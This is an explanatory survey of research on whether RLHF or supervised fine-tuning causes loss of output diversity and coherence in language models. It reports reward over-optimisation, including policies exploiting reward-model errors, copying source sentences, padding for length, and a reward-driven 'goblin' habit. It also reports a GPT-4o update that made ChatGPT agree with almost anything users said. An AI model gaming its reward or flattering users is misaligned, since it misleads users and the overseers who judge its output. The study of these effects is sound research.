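People blamed RLHF for repetitive models before anyone had measured much. In *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), the pseudonymous writer janus described how OpenAI's text-davinci-002 kept giving the same few answers. The model became a common example in arguments about RLHF, although OpenAI had trained it by fine-tuning on highly rated samples, without reinforcement learning. A later post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, tested some of the same prompts on text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. That model did not show the best-known symptom, a fixation on the number 97. These tests were informal and used only a handful of prompts, but they raised a fair question about which training stage causes the repetition.

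Answering this question properly requires a saved copy of one model after each training stage. Karouzos and colleagues had such copies for Olmo 3, a family of open models with 7 billion parameters. The Think models, which reason at length before they answer, and the Instruct models, which answer directly, both go through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. The RL-Zero models go straight from the pretrained base model to reinforcement learning. The researchers drew 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured the embedding distance between answers. The table gives the average change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

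| Models | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

On these figures, SFT is the main cause of diversity loss, and reinforcement learning leaves diversity almost intact. However, Olmo's reinforcement learning uses a variant of GRPO without a KL penalty, while the earlier comparisons used PPO. Its rewards are also verifiable, meaning that a program checks, for instance, whether a maths answer is right, and no model of human preferences scores the style of the text. The results therefore don't show how PPO with a preference-trained reward model would have affected the same checkpoints.

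Results also varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the Instruct models lost 37% of the base model's diversity during reinforcement learning, more than in any other stage except SFT. RL-Zero models kept 99% of the base model's diversity when rewarded for following instructions, but 88% when rewarded for writing code that ran correctly. During reinforcement learning, EAD fell on nearly all tasks, even where the Think models' embedding distance rose, so wording could become less varied while content became more varied.

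RL-Zero's diversity comes with lower accuracy. Its models solved 50% to 61% of GSM8K problems on the first attempt, compared with 93% for the finished Think model.

### The examples matter as much as the method

The Think and Instruct models lost very different amounts of diversity at the SFT stage, though they were trained with the same method on different data. The Think models learned from about 2.3 million reasoning traces written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, while the Instruct data came from a wider range of sources. SFT trains a model to match the variety in its examples, so a model trained on the outputs of two similar models produces similarly narrow outputs. Karouzos and colleagues also turned off the Think models' reasoning when they answered, but this did not restore the diversity, so the loss is in the weights and not in the format.

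The comparison is imperfect because Instruct's SFT stage started from the Think model that had already been through SFT, not from the base model. Retraining on broader data restored 40% of the lost diversity on the median task, so Instruct's 38% loss reflects both the earlier loss and this partial recovery.

Other work suggests that the training data affects how varied a model's outputs are. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, found that fine-tuning on synthetic text from several different sources can limit the loss of variety. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), SFT does not inherently make outputs too similar. Depending on the model and the dataset, outputs can start out less or more varied than the target text, and further fine-tuning can bring their variety closer to the target's in either case.

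This may explain why PPO had such a large effect on Reddit summaries and such a small one on instructions. The Reddit examples came from many people who summarized posts in different ways, so the SFT model had plenty of variety for PPO to remove. AlpacaFarm's SFT examples all came from one model, text-davinci-003, which had already been through RLHF, so an SFT model trained on them may already have lost much of its variety before PPO. Something similar happened in Olmo 3, where DPO removed 23% of the base model's diversity from the Instruct models but only 4% from the Think models, which had little diversity left. Kirk and colleagues' own explanation, that their metrics don't suit long answers, could also be right.

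*Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* (Dang et al., 2025) also traces the early loss of diversity to SFT, in this case on reasoning tasks. It measures pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. During SFT, pass@1 rose while pass@k for larger k quickly fell, because the model increasingly followed a single line of reasoning to a single answer. Reinforcement learning afterwards did not reverse this decline.

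In a controlled series of models, O'Mahony and colleagues (2024) distinguished the diversity of next-token predictions from the diversity of finished outputs. Their paper, *Attributing Mode Collapse in the Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, reports that SFT and reward-based training affect the two differently, which makes it harder to attribute the loss of diversity to one stage. Karouzos and colleagues cite this work as finding that the loss of diversity on creative tasks occurs during reward-based training, not SFT.

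A model can have high token entropy but little diversity of meaning, or the reverse. A model that writes 40-token answers and chooses evenly between two synonyms at every token has an entropy of 0.69 nats per token. It can produce about a trillion different answers, all with the same meaning. If a model instead picks one of 16 topics with equal probability at the first token and has no choice after that, its entropy averages only 0.07 nats per token, but it can give 16 answers that differ in meaning. A training stage that removes synonyms would therefore look harmful when measured by token entropy, even though a reader who wants new ideas would lose nothing.

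### Counting only the outputs that work

Broken outputs can make a model look varied, so Shypula and colleagues take quality into account. For programs, they wrote 108 open-ended prompts and sampled 32 programs per prompt. Each prompt describes the input and lets the model decide what the program should do. A program is valid if it runs on every test input without an error and returns something. Two valid programs count as the same if they give the same outputs.

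Suppose an SFT model and a model trained with reinforcement learning make 32 attempts each at writing a program. The SFT model writes 12 working programs, 10 of them distinct, and the reinforcement learning model writes 28, 16 of them distinct. The SFT model has a higher share of distinct programs among those that work (83% compared with 57%), but a user who wants many distinct working programs gets more from the reinforcement learning model.

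The real results followed this pattern. The table shows the change from SFT models to models trained with reinforcement learning as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Researchers usually call a value above 0.8 large.

| | Programs | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Validity or quality | +3.19 | +5.79 |
| Diversity weighted by quality | +2.49 | +2.76 |
| Diversity regardless of quality | −2.29 | −4.67 |
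| EAD | −1.20 | +3.60 |

The SFT models are more diverse on both tasks when quality is ignored, but less diverse when it is taken into account. Among valid programs alone, Shypula and colleagues found more duplicates from preference-tuned models, a group that includes both DPO and reinforcement learning. These models therefore repeat themselves more, but they produce so many more valid programs that the user still gets more variety.

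The reinforcement learning models' stories had more varied wording, as measured by EAD, but the model judge rated them as more alike in content. This matches what happened to Olmo 3's stories. Even a careful judge may miss some of the loss of variety. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* (2026) classified stories by how they open and by their emotional arc, and found that both became less varied even in models trained with techniques meant to preserve diversity.

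It is less clear how much of this PPO causes, because Shypula and colleagues label a model by the most aggressive method in its training, so a model trained with DPO and then PPO counts as a PPO model. Their comparison of DPO models with reinforcement learning models comes closer to isolating the last step, and it suggests that most of the change happened before reinforcement learning began. For programs, quality-weighted diversity barely changed (−0.14, not statistically significant), while EAD fell further (−0.78). For stories, quality-weighted diversity rose by 0.59, a small part of the total gain over SFT.

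Karouzos and colleagues estimated how much of the lost diversity consisted of errors by measuring embedding distance across all 16 answers and again across only the correct ones. On IFEval, which tests instructions with checkable requirements, 83% of the fall in diversity remained when they counted only correct answers, so most of the lost variety was among correct answers. On maths problems the figure was 57% to 64%. On programming tasks it was 38% for MBPP and under 10% for HumanEval, so most of the variety lost in code was among wrong programs.

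Even where every answer is good, this narrowing reduces the benefit of majority voting, a common way to improve accuracy by sampling many answers and taking the most frequent one. Voting helps only if the samples make different mistakes. With 16 samples on GSM8K, it raised the base model's accuracy by 24 percentage points and the finished Think model's by 0.4. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around popular misconceptions, voting made every model worse because the most frequent answer was often the misconception.

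The strongest evidence about PPO itself is that it reduces per-input diversity in summarisation, which happened in LLaMA and in all five sizes of OPT. The claim that PPO makes a single completion more repetitive is based largely on n-gram counts, which differences in completion length could explain. A fairly simple test would compare repeated 4-gram rates and loop counts in SFT and PPO completions of the same prompts, using windows of equal length and keeping the completions' endings.

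## Are PPO completions less coherent than supervised ones?

PPO completions are not less coherent on average, at least when the PPO run has gone well. In two OpenAI studies, people preferred PPO text to SFT text by a wide margin, and PPO also scored higher on coherence in the one study where people rated it separately. Some other experiments produced worse text, mostly where the reward didn't account for readability or the training omitted the SFT stage or the KL penalty.

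### Summaries with a separate score for coherence

Stiennon and colleagues asked people to rate summaries of Reddit posts from 1 to 7 on four qualities. Coherence was how easy the summary was to read on its own. A 1 meant the summary was impossible to understand, a 4 meant mistakes or confusing phrasing made it a bit hard to follow, and a 7 meant it was perfectly clear. The raters also scored accuracy (whether the statements match the post), coverage (how much of the important information is there) and overall quality.

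PPO models beat SFT models on all four qualities, with the biggest lead in coverage. The averages appear only in charts, but Stiennon and colleagues describe the coherence scores of all their models as high. For overall quality, 45% of summaries from the PPO model with 6.7 billion parameters got a perfect 7, compared with 20% from the SFT model of the same size and 23% of human-written summaries.

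The SFT model already wrote clearly, so PPO had more room to reduce coherence than to improve it, yet average coherence did not fall. This is fairly good evidence against a general decline, but only for short texts. The task called for summaries of fewer than 48 tokens, which leaves little room for a repetitive loop to develop or an argument to become incoherent.

The raters were probably responding to the extra detail in the PPO summaries, as one published example shows. A man asks Reddit for tips before a date at the beach. The SFT summary mentions the date and the beach and asks what to bring and do. The PPO summary is also easy to read, and it adds that this is his first ever date, that they will cycle there and that he is nervous.

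The PPO summary is also longer, as PPO summaries in this study usually were. People preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter PPO model's summaries to human-written ones more often than they did the SFT model's, and length explained about a third of that gap. The same models also summarised news articles without further training. PPO summaries averaged 5.25 for overall quality and 175 characters, while SFT summaries averaged 4.41 and 127 characters. Within each model's output, an extra 100 characters was associated with 0.38 more points for SFT and 0.87 more for PPO. At those rates, the 48 additional characters would account for 0.2 to 0.4 points of the 0.84-point gap.

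### InstructGPT

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) made the same comparison on a much wider range of tasks. They trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and tested it on prompts from OpenAI's customers. Labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to an SFT model of the same size 73% of the time (±2 points). InstructGPT's training also included some of the original pretraining loss, but this made little difference to the preferences.

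The result seems reliable as a measure of preference. Labelers preferred PPO to SFT at all three model sizes, and those who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences to those who had. The researchers also chose the SFT model by its reward-model score, so the baseline was not chosen carelessly.

But the rating form had no question about coherence. Raters gave an overall score from 1 to 7 and answered eleven yes-or-no questions about things such as invented facts, violent content and failure to follow the instruction.

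The closest thing to a coherence rating comes from a separate test of toxic language. The models continued snippets of web text, and labelers scored each output's "continuity", or how plausible it was as the next piece of text. The SFT model had the lowest continuity and was the least preferred. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that it may have been writing very short or degenerate responses.

### What a preference win can hide

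A preference combines several judgements into one. Stiennon and colleagues' instructions for comparing two summaries ranked "essence" (whether the summary represents the post well) first, then clarity, accuracy, purpose, conciseness and style. Across their models, the overall score closely followed coverage. A summary that covers more of the post can therefore be preferred even if it reads slightly worse.

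Later work has kept these categories. In *Curriculum-RLAIF* (2025), the judging prompt defines coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, and an AI judge then picks the better of two summaries on all four together. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) uses nearly identical definitions. When a judge gives only one overall verdict, the win rate doesn't show how much coherence contributed to it.

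Raters are sometimes not asked to judge coherence. For their story-continuation tasks, Ziegler and colleagues asked people to choose the most positive or most vividly descriptive text, and relied on the KL penalty to keep the continuations coherent and on topic.

A preference also shows which answer is better, but not by how much. Suppose a PPO model's coherent answers beat the SFT model's 80% of the time, but 5% of its answers are gibberish and always lose. Its win rate is still 76%, and would fall to 50% only if more than a third of its answers were gibberish.

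Average ratings can also hide occasional incoherence. If coherent answers score 6 and incoherent ones score 1, a model that is incoherent 5% of the time averages 5.75, which beats a model that always scores 5.5. Someone who uses the first model every day will soon see incoherent answers and may well prefer the second.

To find such faults, testers need to score enough completions and report the share with very low coherence scores. A fault that affects 1% of completions will be missing from a random sample of 100 more than a third of the time. In the Reddit study, 45% of summaries got perfect scores, but that figure doesn't show how bad the worst ones were.

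### The summariser that copied whole sentences

An earlier summariser won its comparisons even more decisively, mostly by copying from the source text. Ziegler and colleagues applied PPO to a pretrained model with no SFT stage, and trained the reward model on 60,000 human labels. Raters preferred the resulting summaries to an SFT model's on 97% of Reddit posts and 80% of news articles, and to human-written ones on 96% and 84%.

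The PPO model copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% of the time on news. With SFT before PPO, those rates were only 6% and 30%. The table also shows how often each model began with the first three words of its source, and how many of 30 summaries the researchers judged accurate.

| | SFT | SFT, then PPO | PPO without SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same first three words, Reddit | 1.5% | 7.9% | 28.3% |
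| Same first three words, news | 9.4% | 16.6% | 77.6% |
| Accurate summaries, Reddit | 8 of 30 | 11 of 30 | 26 of 30 |
| Accurate summaries, news | 19 of 30 | 20 of 30 | 29 of 30 |

Copying is an easy way to be accurate. The SFT model paraphrased, often badly, swapping names or merging sentences that didn't belong together. The labelers had instructions to penalise inaccuracy and redundancy but not copying, and Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some of them checked for copied text as a quick test of accuracy. A program that took the first three sentences of the source did even better, beating the PPO model 55% to 45% on Reddit and 60% to 40% on news.

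This copying does not make the PPO summaries incoherent. People wrote the copied sentences, so each one reads well, though the transitions between them can be abrupt. The problem is that the model hardly summarises in its own words, which the preference results alone would not have shown.

Ziegler and colleagues also counted repeated n-grams and sentences within each summary, which few other studies have done. They found very little repetition in summaries from either the SFT or the PPO models. The summaries had at most 75 tokens, so this too is evidence only about short texts.

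### Small models and automatic rewards

*Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing?* (Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues, 2022) reports the clearest drop in rated coherence. In one of its six tasks, GPT-2 with 117 million parameters had to continue a film review in a positive tone. The reward came from a classifier that measured only how positive the text was. Three people rated each of 100 continuations per model for coherence and sentiment, and the perplexity scores were computed with GPT-2. Distinct-2 is the distinct-n measure for two-word sequences.

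| | Coherence | Sentiment | Perplexity | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 4.13 | 3.01 | not given | not given |
| Pretrained model | 3.60 | 3.10 | 32.2 | 0.29 |
| SFT | 3.51 | 3.43 | 35.5 | 0.31 |
| SFT, then PPO | 3.45 | 3.64 | 34.1 | 0.31 |
| PPO without SFT | 3.46 | 3.58 | 33.5 | 0.29 |
| PPO without SFT or KL penalty | 3.16 | 4.36 | 40.7 | 0.20 |

PPO with a KL penalty, applied after SFT, scored 0.06 lower on coherence than SFT alone. The published p-values are 0.001 for this gap but 0.9 for the 0.05 gap between SFT and PPO without SFT. Both comparisons use the same number of ratings on the same scale, so these p-values can hardly both be right. The raters also agreed only slightly more often than chance. The test is therefore best read as finding no real difference in coherence between SFT and PPO with a KL penalty.

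Without the penalty, the text became much more positive, more repetitive and clearly less coherent. All the models wrote 48 tokens per review, so differences in length can't explain the fall in distinct-2. In one sample, the prompt is a thoughtful review of an Ingmar Bergman film about war. The continuation contains "I highly recommend these movies!" three times, along with a rating of 4 out of 5, then one of 5 out of 5, then the start of a third.

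Ramamurthy and colleagues also varied the discount on later rewards, which they normally set to 0.95. Removing the discount, as most RLHF code does, raised PPO's perplexity from 33.5 to 41.0 and improved sentiment slightly. People didn't rate the text from that run, so it is unclear how much worse it read.

Human raters scored SFT alone higher than SFT followed by PPO on two of the four tasks they rated, although adding PPO gave better scores on the automatic metrics for all four. Ramamurthy and colleagues suggest that PPO may have exploited the metrics in ways that only people noticed.

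On two of the tasks, PPO runs that started from the pretrained model learned to repeat pieces of the input, much like the copying summariser. One task was to write a sentence using a given set of words, and the other was to describe part of a table in a sentence. The pretrained model was poor at both. Starting from the SFT model and penalising divergence from it reduced the problem. In both studies, the worst copying came from PPO runs that had skipped SFT.

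### Sixteen-token answers

*Back to Basics* makes a less direct case against PPO. It compares PPO with simpler reinforcement learning methods and with DPO, using LLaMA-7B and a conversation dataset from Anthropic. REINFORCE, the oldest of these methods, treats the completion as a single action and needs no learned value function. RLOO is a version of REINFORCE that compares each sample's reward with the average reward of the other samples for the same prompt. The paper scores each model by how often GPT-4 judged its answer better than the preferred answer in the dataset.

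| Method | Average length in tokens | Perplexity | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 16.5 | 40.4 | 32.0% |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | 47.2 | 27.2 | 55.3% |
| RLOO, four samples | 60.6 | 27.6 | 64.1% |
| DPO | 104.4 | 33.8 | 61.9% |

The PPO model's perplexity of 40.4 was measured on the dataset's preferred answers, not on text the model wrote, so it is not direct evidence of poor fluency. It shows that the model predicted those answers poorly. A model that writes gibberish would do so, but so might a fluent model that has learned to write very short replies, because it would give a high probability to ending an answer long before a typical preferred answer ends.

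The win rate is stronger evidence that something went wrong. On test prompts it hadn't seen, the PPO model lost two times in three to the dataset's preferred answers, even though it started from an SFT model trained to imitate such answers to other prompts in the same dataset. But the comparison doesn't include the SFT model, which may also have lost more often than it won.

PPO's short answers are hard to explain. A KL penalty summed over tokens can favour shorter answers, but REINFORCE and RLOO used the same kind of penalty and wrote about three times as much. PPO did not fail on every task in this study. With a different base model, its summaries of Reddit posts beat the original summaries 68% of the time.

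### Reasoning that is hard to read

Reinforcement learning on maths and code raises a similar problem, because the reward usually depends on the final answer rather than the reasoning before it. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, by applying GRPO directly to a pretrained model. R1-Zero solved hard problems, but according to DeepSeek's report, its reasoning was hard to read and tended to mix languages, such as English and Chinese.

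For R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the model on a small set of readable examples. It also rewarded the model for keeping its reasoning in one language, which slightly reduced accuracy. R1-Zero's faults show that a model can get very good at earning a reward while writing text that people struggle to follow. Because R1-Zero had no SFT stage, they don't show that reinforcement learning made a readable supervised model worse.

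### The conditions under which PPO did worse

The reward seems to matter most. PPO did well against SFT when the reward model was trained on careful human comparisons of whole answers, and its results were mixed when the reward was a sentiment classifier or a word-overlap metric. Human comparisons are not enough, since the copying summariser was also trained using them.

The strength of the KL penalty, β, also matters. Human raters scored InstructGPT highest with β around 0.01 to 0.02, and poorly with β at 0 or 2. In the Reddit study, the policies that had moved furthest from the SFT model wrote worse summaries despite higher reward scores.

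Model size is a weaker predictor of whether PPO completions will be worse than supervised ones. The drop in coherence on film reviews occurred in a very small model, and PPO beat SFT at 1.3 billion parameters in both OpenAI studies, but the sixteen-token answers came from a 7-billion-parameter model.

There is less evidence about the effect of training length. Ouyang and colleagues found no benefit in training a 1.3-billion-parameter model beyond 256,000 completions. They didn't measure whether the text became less coherent after that point, and none of the other experiments here varied only the length of training and asked people to rate coherence.

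## How can a better reward score go with worse text?

PPO raises the reward model's score, which is only an estimate of what people prefer. Early in training, the score and the quality of the text usually rise together. Later, the score can keep rising while the text gets worse, which researchers call over-optimisation. The text can become both garbled and repetitive. SFT doesn't use a learned score, so it can't fail this way.

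### How PPO finds a reward model's mistakes

A reward model learns mostly from completions by the SFT model or by models close to it. Its scores are a fair guide to the quality of that kind of text. But it also scores any other string of tokens, including kinds of text that no labeler ever saw, and some of those scores will be much too high.

At the start of training, PPO samples ordinary completions. Suppose a slightly odd phrasing scores 0.2 higher than the normal one. PPO makes it more probable, so later batches contain more of it, along with variations that the SFT model would almost never have written. Some of these score higher still, and PPO reinforces them too. After hundreds of updates, the policy may mostly write text unlike anything in the comparisons used to train the reward model. Phrasings that the reward model underrates become rarer, so its remaining errors on the samples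 are mostly overestimates.

Selecting for high scores also selects for errors on familiar text. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, describe a simple case in which the score is the true quality plus an independent random error. If both are normally distributed, then

$$\text{expected lead in quality} = \text{lead in score} \times \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}$$

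If true quality and the reward model's error have equal variance, a completion that scores 2 points above average is, on average, only 1 point better, and the other point is error.

This effect makes the improvement smaller than the score suggests, but it can't make the text worse, at least when large errors are as rare as the normal distribution implies. Quality usually falls only if the relationship between score and quality changes as the policy moves away from familiar text. Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, the reward model may learn that longer is always better, and the policy will keep adding words after they stop helping.

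SFT copies the faults in its example answers, but it has no way of discovering that a strange phrase earns a high score.

Over-optimisation also differs from overfitting, as Lambert explains in *Lecture 9*. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones, whereas an over-optimised policy can get high reward scores on new prompts too. Checking the reward on held-out prompts therefore won't reveal the problem.

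### Reddit summaries pushed too far

Stiennon and colleagues trained several PPO policies against one reward model, varying the KL coefficient so that some policies stayed close to the SFT model and others moved far from it. Labelers compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones. They liked the summaries more than the SFT model's when optimisation was light, but their preference fell as optimisation increased, eventually to below the SFT model's level, while the reward model's scores kept rising.

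OpenAI's blog post *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, about the same work, adds that the best summaries had about the same predicted reward as the 99th percentile of human-written ones. The reward model seems to have been useful up to roughly the level of the best human-written text and misleading above it.

The most heavily optimised policy had a KL divergence of about 250 nats from the SFT model, compared with 14 for the 6.7-billion-parameter policy in the study's main results. One post it summarised was by a 28-year-old man who wondered if he was too old to take up gymnastics. The summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". Stiennon and colleagues note that such summaries still give the rough gist of the post.

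The policy's summaries also varied very little from one post to the next. Eight of its published summaries, on subjects ranging from a broken fridge to a secretive girlfriend, all contain the phrase "negatively effecting" and the misspelling "thoght". Most end with a plea for help, usually spelled "halp".

The pleas for help may come from a bias in the reward model. Stiennon and colleagues took human-written summaries from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people aren't asking for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the end. Their 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored the version with the question higher 66% of the time. The over-optimised policy was trained against an earlier reward model of the same size, which could well have had the same bias.

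Another test compared a post's title with the same title written twice, and the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model gave the repeated title the higher score 42% of the time. The smaller model made this mistake only 15% of the time, but it had a different weakness for PPO to exploit. It did worse on the pointless question, to which the larger model gave the higher score in about a quarter of cases.

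### Where quality peaks

Measuring over-optimisation precisely would take a huge number of human ratings, so Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, whose scores they treated as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of completions, and the researchers used most of them to train smaller "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised completions against a proxy, using either PPO or best-of-n, and scored the results with the gold model. Most of the PPO runs had no KL penalty.

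Two formulas fit the gold scores well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

- $R$ is the average gold score, with the SFT model's average set to 0.
- $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the SFT model.
- $\alpha$ sets how steeply quality rises at first.
- $\beta$ sets how strongly over-optimisation pulls it back down. It has nothing to do with the KL penalty coefficient, which has the same symbol.

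The two methods have separate values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The RL formula isn't reliable very close to $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite.

For RL, the gold score peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where the slope of the curve is zero. With the invented values $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the peak is at $d = e^2 \approx 7.4$, or a divergence of about 55 nats.

| KL divergence (nats) | $d$ | Gold score |
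|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| 9 | 3.0 | 1.14 |
| 55 | 7.4 | 1.48 |
| 200 | 14.1 | 0.99 |
| 403 | 20.1 | 0.00 |
| 600 | 24.5 | −0.97 |

In this example, the policy's gain over the SFT model falls back to zero at 403 nats, and beyond that the policy is worse.

In the RL runs, larger proxy models had a lower $\beta$ but nearly the same $\alpha$. If $\beta$ falls from 0.2 to 0.15 in the example, the gold score peaks at 403 nats instead of 55, and its maximum doubles to about 3.0. A moderate improvement in the reward model can therefore allow much more optimisation. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

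For best-of-n, the peak is at $d = \alpha / 2\beta$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, $d$ is 2, which corresponds to a divergence of 4 nats and takes about 150 samples per prompt. Gao and colleagues confirmed that RL needs far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the text and to over-optimise it, because each PPO update alters a policy that earlier updates have already changed. A divergence of 10 nats can therefore be too much for best-of-n but modest for RL.

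Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

The averages are smoother than the results for any single prompt. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer with the highest proxy score among 10 samples was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Among 100 samples, it was an answer about a tornado full of debris, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, it was an answer about a pothole. Its gold score was 0.55, higher than the sponge's, which shows that the gold model makes mistakes too. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out any gap between the gold labels and what people want.

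An experiment at Anthropic found a similar divergence using real preference data. According to Lambert's *Over Optimization*, the researchers split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half and optimised a policy against only the first model. After about 150,000 training samples, improvements in the policy's score on the first model stopped carrying over to the second.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, examined how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The achievable improvement was roughly proportional to

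$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence the policy is allowed. Once $K$ exceeds about $\log M$, moving further from the reference policy brings no more improvement and risks over-optimisation.

The logarithm appears because optimising a reward is like picking the best of many random draws. The best of $m$ draws from a normal distribution improves only as $\sqrt{2 \log m}$, and a limited set of comparisons gives information about a limited number of draws. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles $\log M$, which raises the ceiling by 41%. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n and a method that reweights the reference policy by reward. PPO uses KL divergence less efficiently than these methods, so their formula doesn't give a safe limit for PPO.

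### Length, lists and stock phrases

Reward models are best known for overrating length. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained LLaMA-7B models with PPO on three datasets: WebGPT, which has long answers to general questions, compared by people; Stack, which has technical answers ranked by upvotes; and RLCD, which has conversations with automatically generated preferences.

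To separate the effect of length from other improvements, Singhal and colleagues grouped answers into 20-token length ranges and compared SFT and PPO scores within each range. They also ran PPO without a reward model, using a reward that depended only on how close an answer was to a target length. Win rates in the table are against the SFT model.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens, SFT | 100 | 203 | 59 |
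| Average tokens, PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate, normal PPO | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, PPO rewarded only for length | 56% | 59% | 64% |

On WebGPT, almost all of the increase in reward came from writing longer answers. PPO with a reward based only on length worked about as well as PPO with a trained reward model on all three datasets. The judges were language models standing in for people, and a preference for longer answers may explain part of this result, but not all of it. On WebGPT and RLCD, choosing the longest of eight SFT answers produced longer text than length-only PPO did, yet won only 48% and 52% of comparisons.

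The preference data was only mildly biased towards longer answers, which were preferred in 56% of WebGPT pairs, 60% of Stack pairs and 63% of RLCD pairs. Yet among answers to the same prompt, the correlation between length and reward was 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 respectively. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward models had trouble learning from most comparisons and relied heavily on a few easy ones, in which the longer answer usually won. When a reward model was confidently wrong, it had usually scored the longer answer higher.

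A reward for length can encourage repetition indirectly. After a policy has produced all its relevant content, it can still earn more reward by restating a point or going off topic, as in the PPO model's answer about cactus soil.

Human taste accounts for some of this. OpenAI reports that its labelers tended to prefer longer summaries, and that the models adapted by writing up to the length limit. But the reward models preferred length more strongly than the labelers did. When Stiennon and colleagues had people edit summaries to improve them, other people preferred the improved version 76% of the time if it was shorter and 89% if it was longer. The larger reward model also preferred the longer improved versions 89% of the time, but the shorter ones only 66%.

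There is less evidence about formatting and stock phrases. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) examines five stylistic biases in reward models, including ones related to length and the number of paragraph breaks. In the Lambert lecture, example answers from three open models shift from solid prose to headers and numbered lists after preference training. Those models were trained with DPO, not PPO, and Lambert considers the new format easier to read. He also lists "Certainly!", "As an AI language model", repetition and hedging as typical of over-optimised early chat models. These observations are informal and don't show how much any particular reward model favoured each phrase.

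More recent reward models have different biases. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five, including one that led a major benchmark. On school maths problems, they compared an incorrect answer separately with a concise correct answer (171 words on average) and a padded correct answer (477 words). An unbiased reward model would prefer the correct answer equally often in both comparisons. An older model preferred it much more often when it was padded. Several newer ones preferred it less often, probably because their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers and had overcorrected. PPO against one of these might make answers too short.

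All five reward models also scored confident wrong answers above hesitant wrong ones. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers reduced the reward models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. Scores also rose or fell depending on how closely an answer's style resembled that of particular language models. Fein and colleagues reduced the length and uncertainty biases by removing one direction from the reward model's internal representation, but this didn't work well for style. A policy trained against such a reward model could drift towards the same style on every subject, even if no single phrase raised the reward much.

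### The goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces one of ChatGPT's verbal habits to a specific reward. It reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" rose by 52%. The words appeared mostly in metaphors. Each use was harmless, but users began to notice how often the words came up.

The first clue was ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". It used the word nearly 80 times as often per response as the rest of ChatGPT. Its instructions asked for playful language, which could explain some of the mentions. OpenAI then compared answers to the same tasks during reinforcement learning, with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored answers with those words higher in 76.2%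 of the datasets OpenAI checked.

This reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training, mentions of goblins increased by nearly the same proportion in answers with and without those instructions. Some of the model's answers also became SFT data, which reinforced the habit. OpenAI found many examples mentioning goblins and gremlins in the SFT data for GPT-5.5, and raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons also appeared unusually often. So although SFT can't itself exploit a reward model, it can pass on a habit that a reward created earlier.

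OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training, so OpenAI added an instruction against mentioning goblins to its coding tool, Codex. The account doesn't name the reinforcement learning algorithm, but any method that reinforces high-scoring samples could produce the same result.

A more serious case was the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which made ChatGPT agree with almost anything users told it. OpenAI withdrew the update after three days. According to Lambert, it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which outweighed the other rewards. The new model did well on standard tests and trial users preferred it, but expert testers had reported that it felt off.

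### Rewards checked by a program

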